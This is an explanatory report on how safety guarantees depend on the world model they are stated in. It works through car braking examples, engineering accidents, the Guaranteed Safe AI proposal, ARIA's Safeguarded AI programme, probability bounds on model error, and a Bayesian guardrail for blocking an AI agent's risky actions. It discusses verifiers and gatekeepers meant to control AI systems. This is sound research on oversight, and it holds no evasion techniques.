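# Whose world model a safety guarantee is stated in, and why it matters

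## What a safety guarantee says and where the world model enters

A safety guarantee is a claim, proved or argued, that a system will keep the consequences of its behaviour within acceptable limits. Engineers write such claims for lifts, railway crossings and aircraft, and some researchers hope to write them for AI systems. Every such claim depends on a description of the system's surroundings and how they respond to it, such as how hard a tyre can grip a road or whether drivers stop at a red light. This description, called the world model, may be a set of equations or a paragraph of plain English. The people who prove, approve and rely on a guarantee often work from different world models, and a guarantee that holds in one can fail in another.

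### The parts of a guarantee

Written out in full, a guarantee has this form:

*In world model M, system S satisfies specification P.*

The specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier, which can be a procedure or a person, checks that the claim follows from the world model M and the specification. An assumption is anything that must be true of the world for the claim to hold but has not been established, and most assumptions are part of M.

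Software engineers have used versions of this form for decades. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote it as an entailment in which the properties of the environment and the behaviour of the machine together imply that the customer's requirement is met. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier that takes a system, an environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, applies the same scheme to a self-driving car, whose environment is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it. The names "world model" and "verifier" come from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems that carry quantitative guarantees. Jackson uses "specification"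 for the machine's behaviour at its interface, and "requirement" for what this report calls the specification.

All these versions include a description of the environment among their premises. Wing notes that verification has to assume that the descriptions of the environment and of the property are correct. A valid proof can therefore rest on a false description of the road.

Some safety claims do not depend on a world model because they concern only the system's outputs. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of a traffic light. An engineer can show from the controller's design that it never turns two crossing directions green together. To show that crossing cars never collide, the engineer must also assume that drivers obey the signals and that their cars work. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that, for AI, one can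 verify relations between inputs and outputs without a world model, but not relations between inputs and outcomes. For example, a developer could check a chatbot's text for banned phrases without knowing anything about its users, but would need to know about the people who follow its advice to tell whether it harms them.

Jackson's lift controller shows how a world model links an output to an outcome. The controller can only switch a motor and read a sensor, but the passenger cares where the lift stops, which depends on two facts about the equipment. On the way up, the sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. So a controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on stops the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the lift coast for 12 inches, the same program with the same output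 stops it nearly four inches above the floor.

### A car that must stop

The same reasoning applies to a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its software needs 0.5 s to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes in full. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle that comes into view 40 m ahead. In the developer's world model the car holds its speed until the brakes act and then slows at a constant 8 m/s², a figure for dry road. For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the car needs

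*stopping distance = vt + v²/2a*

The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and 400/16 = 25 m while braking. It stops after 35 m, with 5 m to spare, so the guarantee holds.

On a wet road, with braking of 5 m/s², the second term grows to 400/10 = 40 m and the total to 50 m. The guarantee fails even though the software is unchanged, and the car reaches the obstacle still moving at 10 m/s. Since 30 m remain once the brakes act, the car needs braking of at least 400/60, or about 6.7 m/s², to stop in time. The guarantee is true in exactly those world models that assume at least this much braking.

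Four parties have a stake in this car, and each describes its surroundings differently.

| Party | World model | Result at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dry road; obstacle in view at 40 m | Stops after 35 m |
| Regulator | Dry or wet road; obstacle in view at 40 m | Needs 50 m when wet; hits at 10 m/s |
| User | Dry road; also a pedestrian who steps out at 15 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 18 m/s |
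| Car's software | Whichever surface its sensors indicate | Depends on the estimate and on the actual road |

The regulator wants the guarantee to hold in every world model in a collection, called a model set. The car doesn't meet this requirement because it fails in one of the models. A lower speed would fix this, because at 17.6 m/s the car stops within 40 m even on a wet road.

The user's expectation is much harder to meet. The car travels 10 of the 15 metres before the brakes act, and stopping in the remaining 5 would require a deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity and far more than road tyres can deliver. The car could avoid hitting this pedestrian only if it were travelling at no more than 12 m/s on a dry road or 10 m/s on a wet one.

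Even "the developer's world model" is a simplification, because one developer can have several that conflict. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the perception software, the planner, the simulator, the checks made during driving and the safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) may each encode a different idea of the system's operating limits.

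### How world models differ

The regulator and the developer differ over dynamics, or what happens next in a given situation. Both picture the same car, obstacle and distance, but one allows for weaker braking. Such differences are often about a quantity that can be measured. Godfrey and colleagues describe a railway crossing whose gate starts to close when a train is 200 m away and takes 10 s to come down. The gate is down in time only if trains travel below 20 m/s, so an engineer who wants to rely on the gate has to find out how fast the trains go.

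A world model's scope is the set of situations it includes. The developer's equation also works for a pedestrian at 15 m, where it gives a collision. But the developer limited the guarantee to obstacles in view at 40 m, and the user did not. Official rules have similar limits. The US standard on automatic emergency braking applies to vehicles rated at up to 4,536 kg, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. In the standard's tests, the brakes must intervene at up to 90 mph for a moving vehicle ahead but only up to 45 mph, about 20 m/s, for a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

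Writing down every limit on a guarantee is probably hopeless. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, and a customer who runs a toaster inside it, turns it upside down or unplugs it. No sensible contract lists these exclusions, because buyer and seller fill them in from common sense, which works as long as they share it.

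A gap in a world model's vocabulary is harder to notice because it limits what the model can describe. The developer's world model has only one kind of object, an obstacle at a distance. A user may want the car to swerve into a cardboard box if that spares a child. No one can state that wish, let alone verify that the car meets it, in a world model with no terms for "child", "box" or "swerve". A more accurate braking figure does not add those terms. Seshia and colleagues doubt that engineers can always close such gaps. They write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that need modelling for a car in rush-hour city traffic.

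Two parties can also use the same word for different things. Jackson's remedy is the designation, a written rule for recognising in the world whatever a formal term refers to. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not to the valve's position. This mistake contributed to the accident, and Jackson argues that an explicit designation for "valve shut" would have made it harder to make.

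The remaining difference is in beliefs about the present situation, which the operators at Three Mile Island also illustrate. A person or program can have the right dynamics and every relevant term, and still be mistaken about the current state. Suppose the car's software contains the correct braking figures for both surfaces and is set to slow to 17.6 m/s whenever the road is wet. If its sensors mistake a wet road for a dry one, the car stays at 20 m/s. The weak deceleration will reveal the error once the brakes act, but by then the car needs 40 m to stop and has only 30 m left. Seshia and colleagues therefore want designers to choose assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. In this car, the monitor would have to detect the water before the obstacle came into view.

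### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the developer forgets the reaction time and promises that the car stops within 25 m. This guarantee is false because the car needs 35 m in the developer's own world model, where the road is dry. The claim does not follow from its premises, so a competent verifier can find the mistake without a road test.

The promise of 35 m on a dry road contains no such mistake. If the developer gives it for a car that will drive on wet roads, the guarantee is true but doesn't cover those roads, and rechecking the proof will not reveal the problem. Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows only that a program and its specification are consistent with each other, and both are written in terms of the same world model. Whether that model fits the world is a separate question, for which he thought no theory existed. His example is the American missile warning station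 at Thule, Greenland, which reported a large Soviet attack on 5 October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem. A simulation would not have revealed it either, since it would have been built from the same world model. Godfrey and colleagues write that mathematics can prove something about a model, but showing that the model is right takes evidence.

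They illustrate it with an airliner that overran a wet runway. In their reconstruction, the designers wanted reverse thrust to be available only when the aircraft was moving on the runway, and took turning wheels as the sign of that. The logic was valid, but the assumption fails on a wet runway, where wheels can slide without turning. The accident their account resembles, that of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993, differed slightly. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing gear did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing, which delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers by about nine seconds. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and named the braking logic as an additional cause. In both versions, the designers treated a sensor reading as equivalent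 to a fact about the aircraft, and during the landing the reading did not match the fact.

A different problem arises when a guarantee is true but someone misreads it. Suppose the road is dry, obstacles come into view at 40 m, and the car does everything the developer promised, but the user has concluded that it will stop for a pedestrian at 15 m. The person who misreads a guarantee can even be the one who wrote it. Smith imagines a programmer who specifies that a factoring program, given a number, must return two numbers whose product is that number. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14.

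According to Jackson, misreadings last because a reader who meets a term without a designation guesses at its meaning, and when a later statement looks false, adjusts the guess instead of challenging the statement. A user who reads that the car "stops for obstacles" and then sees it fail to stop for a cyclist may decide that cyclists are not obstacles. The user can then read every sentence in the guarantee as true without ever finding out what the developer meant.

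Whether a crash results from a misread guarantee or a wrong world model can depend on what the developer wrote down. If the guarantee specifies braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road and a driver relies on it in the rain, the driver has misread it. If the developer offered the car for use in a particular city on the assumption that its roads stay dry, the guarantee's world model was wrong. If the document states only that the car stops for obstacles within 40 m, without a world model, readers can't tell from it which failure occurred.

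## How developers build the world model behind a guarantee

Readers can check a guarantee's assumptions only if someone has written them down. Guaranteed safe AI, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for writing down these assumptions for AI systems. They want the developer of a safety-critical AI system to state the guarantee as a number, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. The developer may train the system in any way, and nobody needs to understand its inner workings, as long as the verifier can show that the system meets the specification in the world model.

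In their formal definition, a world model takes the present state of the world and the AI system's action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with a single distribution is an ordinary forecast. A larger set means the developer doesn't know which forecast is right and wants the guarantee to hold for all of them. The world model should also include every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification, which is the requirement critics most doubt anyone can meet.

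### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods for building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The methods also differ in who can check the result.

| Level | World model | Who can inspect it | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | Nobody, including the developer | That the world resembles the training and test conditions |
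| 1 | A trained simulator with unreadable workings | Anyone with access can compare its predictions with events | Its predictions in new situations |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many causal models | Experts can check that it gives weight to models they already accept | Everything else it generates |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | The auditors, and readers with experts of their own | The auditors' judgement |
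| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Anyone who can run a proof checker | The physics, and measurements of the starting state |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | There is nothing to inspect | Nothing about the surroundings |

Ordinary road testing is at level 0. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions on the road stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The test report doesn't state the assumption that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, so a regulator who doubts it has no written claim to dispute.

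At level 1, the developer might train a neural network on recorded journeys and use it as the simulator. A regulator can replay other journeys and check whether the predictions match. But learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data, and black ice may be one such situation.

Level 2 replaces the single simulator with many causal models. Each model lists some variables and how they affect one another, such as how braking depends on water depth and tyre wear. The learning system gives more weight to models that fit the data better. Calculating these weights exactly usually takes too much computation, so developers would have to approximate them. A tyre engineer could check whether the standard textbook model gets a reasonable weight, but could not read all the other models.

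At level 3, experts read the whole model. AI can write the first draft, for instance by using a language model to turn scientific papers into a program, but much of the knowledge has to come from people. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. A hospital that relies on a guarantee about drug deliveries could ask its own logistics staff whether the model matches their experience, but a patient could do little more than trust the staff's judgment.

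At level 4, a proof from physics would replace the experts' opinion of the dynamics, but developers would still need measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

Level 5 severely limits what developers can guarantee. A guarantee that a traffic light never shows green in two crossing directions comes close to this level, since it holds whatever the traffic does, but it does not rule out collisions. A developer who wants to guarantee something about outcomes on an ordinary street has to accept a lower level for at least part of the system. The levels can be mixed, with strong models of the sensors and weaker ones of the people nearby. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the ARIA programme's first thesis, aimed at levels 2 to 4 and required teams of people to audit the world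 models, since every certificate would depend on them.

### Allowing more than the world can do

A world model is a *sound over-approximation* if it allows everything that the world can do, and perhaps more. If the specification holds for everything the model allows, it also holds for everything that can happen, so the model does not have to predict exactly what a driver will do. However, the verifier may raise false alarms, rejecting a safe system because of an event that the model allows but that never happens in the world.

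Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic instead, which means that the world model contains a set of things a person might do but no probabilities for them. The verifier must then check the specification against every action in the set.

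Suppose the car from the earlier example is following another car, both at 20 m/s on a dry road, and the specification is never to hit the car in front. The following car stops in 35 m, as before. The gap it needs is 35 m minus the shortest distance in which the car in front can stop, and that distance depends on what the world model allows the driver in front to do.

| What may happen in front | Shortest stop of the car in front | Gap needed | Cars per hour in one lane |
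|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 25 m | 10 m | 4,800 |
| Driver brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 20 m | 15 m | 3,600 |
| Car may also stop dead against a fallen tree | 0 m | 35 m | 1,800 |

(The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps the stated gap.)

Each row includes the possibilities in the rows above it, so a guarantee that covers the fallen tree holds for a reader with any of the three world models. But it requires more than three times the gap, and the lane carries well under half the traffic. A developer whose car keeps a 15 m gap can prove the claim for hard braking but not for the tree. If the world model also lets a driver in the next lane cut in at any distance, no gap is large enough, and the developer can't prove the claim until someone narrows the possibilities again.

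Wide sets are useful when readers disagree, because the developer and the regulator only have to agree that nothing outside the set happens. With a probabilistic model, they would have to agree on how often drivers brake hard. But the 10 m gap is safe only if no car on the road can brake harder than 8 m/s², which is an assumption that a proof inside the world model can't establish.

### The dispute over open environments

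Critics of guaranteed safe AI say that nobody can build an adequate world model of an open environment, where people, organisms and other software respond to an AI system in ways no one can list. Most successful proofs today are about programs. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's Mars landing but had no proof that the rover would land safely.

Biology is the most contested case. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that approves a DNA sequence for synthesis only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the role of about 40 percent of RNA is unknown. Even with the right biological laws, the verifier would need detailed measurements of the bodies the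 sequence might affect.

Over-approximation partly avoids the need for a detailed world model. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could reject every sequence whose proteins might be able to get the virus into a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it requires much less biological knowledge than simulating a body. However, the check covers only one route to harm. A person could insert a dangerous sequence into cells by gene editing, and a test for cell entry would not catch it. The world model would therefore over-approximate viral infection but not harm in general, and a reader who saw only the word "safe" might not notice.

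Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest guarantee, that a synthesis machine cannot make certain pathogens. The proof is about the machine, so it avoids most of the biology, but readers have to trust whoever drew up the list of pathogens.

The paper gives several replies to the general objection. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by a corresponding amount. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is unconvincing because a dangerous AI system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every action the system might take.

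Their best reply is that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is a fair point against someone who prefers testing, since the million test miles also depend on an assumption about other drivers. But it doesn't show that an adequate world model exists. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and add that where nobody can build one, presumably nobody can ensure by other means that the AI system meets the specification.

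Making assumptions explicit also helps less than the reply suggests. Developers can write down only the assumptions they are aware of, and the designers of the Thule warning station would not have listed one about the moon. The assumptions in a level 1 simulator are hardly explicit, because no one can read them. A false assumption also does more damage in a guarantee than in a test report if readers take the word "guarantee" at face value and drop other precautions.

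In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looked for applications in which scientists already understand the main processes and can measure them in enough detail, and in which small initial differences don't overwhelm the outcome. Candidates included electricity grids and supply chains. These criteria imply that the method is a poor fit for a chatbot, whose advice can reach anyone and be put to any use. The two sides still disagree about how much of the danger from AI arises in applications that meet the criteria, and the critics are probably right that much of it does not.

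### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA originally planned to place powerful AI systems behind a "gatekeeper", which would let them act only within limits it could verify. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies around the world to deploy advanced AI only in this way. It set aside £18m for one organisation to train AI systems to build world models, find proofs and control machinery safely.

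That organisation never got the money. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity, where it now supports eight projects with £22m.

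Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, moves the £18m into tooling in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Tooling here means the languages, databases and interfaces that people and AI agents use to write world models and check proofs. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

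Software is a sensible place to start because its world model can be small. For translating code between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were urgency and the pace of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. Until that happens, the programme will produce little evidence about the open environments that critics have in mind.

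Ammann writes in the new thesis that, as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If AI agents find the proofs and a small, trusted program checks them, someone still has to read the premises, though not the proofs. ARIA therefore wants tools that help people state their goals and assumptions, including knowledge that is tacit or spread among several parties, and tools that look for hidden assumptions and produce counterexamples. It also wants organisations to be able to rely on proofs they didn't produce.

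### Can stakeholders settle facts as well as values?

A specification contains choices, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Six teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme work on its social side. Markus Brill, who leads one of them, studies how to combine people's safety preferences.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, including Brill, ask which of several options a society should permit. Each participant says how much they value each option and which ones they find acceptable. The simplest rule permits any option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Another protects minorities by letting a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable and rank low enough. Larger groups can block more options. Suppose 100 people consider ten driving policies. A group of 30 can block a policy if none of them accepts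 it and they all agree on at least eight others that are better. Under a third principle, an option does not have consent when a clearly better one is available.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) instead describes a search for a deployment that every stakeholder accepts by their own measure and threshold, or for a certificate that none exists. A mixture of options can be acceptable to everyone even when no single option is, for instance sending 90% of requests to a capable but riskier AI system and 10% to a more robust one.

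These methods take preferences or verdicts as input, and people can give the same verdict for different reasons. One person may reject a speed limit of 20 m/s because she thinks the road is often wet, and another because he wants a larger margin on a dry road. Only the first would change her mind if she learned that the road was dry, but a record of their verdicts does not distinguish the two.

Bargaining can reasonably settle the second person's complaint. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but notes that people accept voting to manage it. A compromise on the first person's complaint, however, can be wrong for everyone. If the developer and the regulator average their braking figures of 8 and 5 m/s² and lower the speed to match, the car travels at 19.8 m/s. On a wet road it still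 hits the obstacle, at about 9.5 m/s instead of 10.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not separate factual assumptions from judgments about acceptable risk when they say that regulators and society can challenge a developer's assumptions for not being "socially acceptable". A factual assumption, such as a braking figure, has to be correct, or at least cautious.

Stakeholders can still contribute to the world model. A cyclist may know that a junction floods and may mention it in an interview before anyone writes a proof. The developer and the cyclist don't have to persuade each other, because the developer can measure the braking there or, if that isn't possible, put both figures into the model set and lower the speed to 17.6 m/s, as before.

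This works only while the set of possibilities stays small. If every participant can add one, someone will add the driver who cuts in at any distance, and the developer won't be able to prove anything. Somebody has to decide which possibilities are too remote to include, and that decision is partly about values. The participants could reasonably vote to leave out events that happen less than once in a billion kilometres, perhaps with a veto for the people who would be hit. Traffic records, rather than a vote, should determine whether drivers cut in that rarely.

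## How much a guarantee is worth when the world model may be wrong

Whatever a developer leaves out of a world model, by vote or by oversight, can still happen. A few short formulas show how much this possibility should weaken a guarantee. Each requires a number for how much the reader trusts the world model, and that number is often harder to find than the proof.

### Errors that build up step by step

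Dalrymple and colleagues put the simplest formula in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system meets its specification for *n* steps in the world model. Suppose also that at each step the world model has a chance of at most *e* of being wrong, given that it has not been wrong before. It then gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − *e*, the first two with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and all of them with probability at least

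*(1 − e)ⁿ*

As long as the world model is right, the proof covers what happens, so the specification holds in the real world with at least the probability that the model is right.

With *e* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 10,000, the result is about 37%. A car whose software makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. So if the world model is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, a proof of certain safety gives only about 37% assurance for a short drive. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in a million.

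The 37% is a minimum, and the true probability may be much higher, because many wrong predictions do no harm. It also matters whether the errors are independent. Suppose the only possible error is in the braking figure, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong for the whole journey. If the figure is right at the first step, it is right at every step, so the specification holds with probability at least 99.99% however long the journey lasts.

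A world model that predicts a single outcome is either right or wrong at each step, but a prediction that the car in front has a 70% chance of braking is harder to check, because it is consistent with either outcome. The usual measure of error for such predictions is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and that event's true probability. If the true chance of braking is 72% and nothing else is uncertain, the distance is 0.02.

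If this distance is at most *d* at every step, whatever has happened so far, then the probability of any event over *n* steps differs between the world model and the world by at most *nd*. The reason is easiest to see if the two are run side by side. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the standard result that their random outcomes can be paired so that they differ at a given step with probability at most *d*. The probability that the two runs have separated by step *n* is then at most *nd*. An event can happen in one run but not the other only if they have separated, so its probability in the two can differ by no more than this.

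This sum is too pessimistic over long periods because it counts runs that have already separated as if they could separate again. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) track the overlap between the two distributions and find that at least (1 − *d*)ⁿ of it remains after *n* steps, so the difference is at most 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. They also construct a case that reaches this limit. In one model, a system stays in a good state for ever, and in the other, it has a fixed chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. For *d* = 1/10,000, the two limits compare as follows.

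| Steps | Driving time | Simple limit, *nd* | Tighter limit, 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 100% | 63% |

If a developer proves that the chance of a crash within 1,000 steps is at most one in a million in the world model, a reader who knows only that *d* is 1/10,000 can conclude that the real chance is at most about 9.5%. Nearly all of that 9.5% is an allowance for model error.

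A developer can keep errors from accumulating by predicting the final outcome directly instead of simulating each step. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the error limit for a step-by-step simulator grows with the number of steps, while the limit for a direct prediction depends only on the error of that prediction. That error may still be large, and a regulator who doubts the prediction has no intermediate steps to check against what actually happens.

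The value of *d* must also hold in every situation the AI system can reach. A developer who checks predictions against recorded journeys learns the average error on roads that people already drive. An AI system that plans with the world model may leave those roads. It will also tend to favour actions whose dangers the world model underestimates, because those actions look better than they are.

### Two readers of one proof

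Readers who can't estimate an error for each step can ask how likely the whole argument is to be sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is correct. The probability a reader needs is

*P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)*

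Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Suppose a developer proves that an AI system has at most a one in a million chance of causing serious harm in a year. The developer and the regulator both accept the proof and agree that the chance of harm would be 10% if the world model failed. But the developer is 99.9% sure of the world model, and the regulator is only 95% sure.

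| Reader | Risk if the world model holds | Risk if it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.999 × 0.000001 | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Regulator | 0.95 × 0.000001 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | About 1 in 200 |

The regulator's total is about fifty times the developer's, even though they agree on every line of the proof. A stronger proof would barely change either total, even if it lowered the proved bound to one in a billion.

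If the law allows a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the developer will want to deploy the system and the regulator will refuse. The developer could try to raise the regulator's confidence in the world model to just over 99%, or reduce the chance of harm after the world model fails to just under 2%, for instance by limiting what the AI system controls. Reducing the harm is often easier because the regulator can go on doubting the world model. However, the 10% and 2% chances of harm after a failure come from a second, rougher world model, and the developer and the regulator may disagree about that one too.

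Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong. A computer-checked proof removes most of the risk of calculation errors but leaves the risk of model and theory errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a theory error, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

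A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work in the United States, physicists put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate for accelerators was lower still, below one in a trillion. The formula allows for such cases by multiplying the chance of a flaw by the chance of harm given the flaw.

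Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk as raise it, but a risk of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. The correction therefore matters most for very small proved risks, which are the ones developers of dangerous systems will want to advertise. If the proof had allowed a 10% chance of harm, the regulator's doubts would have made no difference to the total.

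### What high confidence supports

The two readers agreed on how bad things would be if the world model failed, but often nobody knows this. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) work out what an engineer can claim in that case if the engineer is willing to say only that, with confidence 1 − *x*, the system fails on at most a fraction *y* of the occasions when it has to act.

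The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the failure rate at exactly *y* if the engineer is right and at 1 if the engineer is wrong. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then at most

*(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy*

An engineer who is 99.9% confident that a car fails to brake at most once in 10,000 emergencies has a doubt of *x* = 0.001 and a failure rate of at most *y* = 0.0001. The formula gives 0.0010999, or about 1 in 909. This is about eleven times *y*, and most of it comes from the engineer's doubt. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with the same *y*, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence. Even a proof that the car never fails could not bring the figure below *x*.

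This figure is for a single emergency, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to work out the chance of surviving many. The engineer's doubt concerns one fact, which is either true in all the emergencies or false in all of them. In the worst case that fits the engineer's belief, the car's chance of getting through 1,000 emergencies is therefore 0.999 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Multiplying the single-emergency figure by itself 1,000 times would give only 33%.

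The failure probability that can be claimed for a single occasion improves quickly at first as the system runs without failing. Someone who is 99% confident that the system's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only about 1 in 95. After 50 occasions without a failure, they can claim about 1 in 1,750. No record, however long, can improve the claim beyond 1 in 2,000 unless they also give some probability to the system having no faults at all.

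These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure and, as with the million test miles, that the recorded occasions are typical of future ones. Fifty stops on a dry road therefore do little to reduce a reader's doubts about wet roads.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to newly certified systems such as aircraft. If regulators are 99% sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than one in 1,000, they accept a risk of about one in 100,000 on an early flight. They find that lowering such figures can take long experience. Starting from 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 1,000 missions without an accident.

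*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) recommends a "backup" claim, which limits the risk if the main claim is false. In its example, 90% of new airliner types have an accident rate of one in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have a rate of one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. If the manufacturer could show that even the bad types have at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

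A backup claim is worth little if it depends on the assumption that is in doubt. For the car, a second calculation with the same braking figure adds almost nothing, whereas evidence that people usually survive a collision at the car's top speed would hold on any surface. The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, has backups that don't depend on the claims before them. Physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that any that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, in which case the ones made by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Their last argument, meant to hold even if the first two failed, was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed very dense stars, which have survived.

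### The worst theory that is still plausible

A developer can build doubt about the world model into an AI system's safeguards instead of leaving it to the reader. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, the others can outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. If it always adopts the most alarming forecast, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with an implausible theory can block every action. They propose using the most alarming forecast among members whose theories are still plausible.

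A theory here is a world model that gives probabilities. The system starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. It then ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. A guardrail blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a chance of harm.

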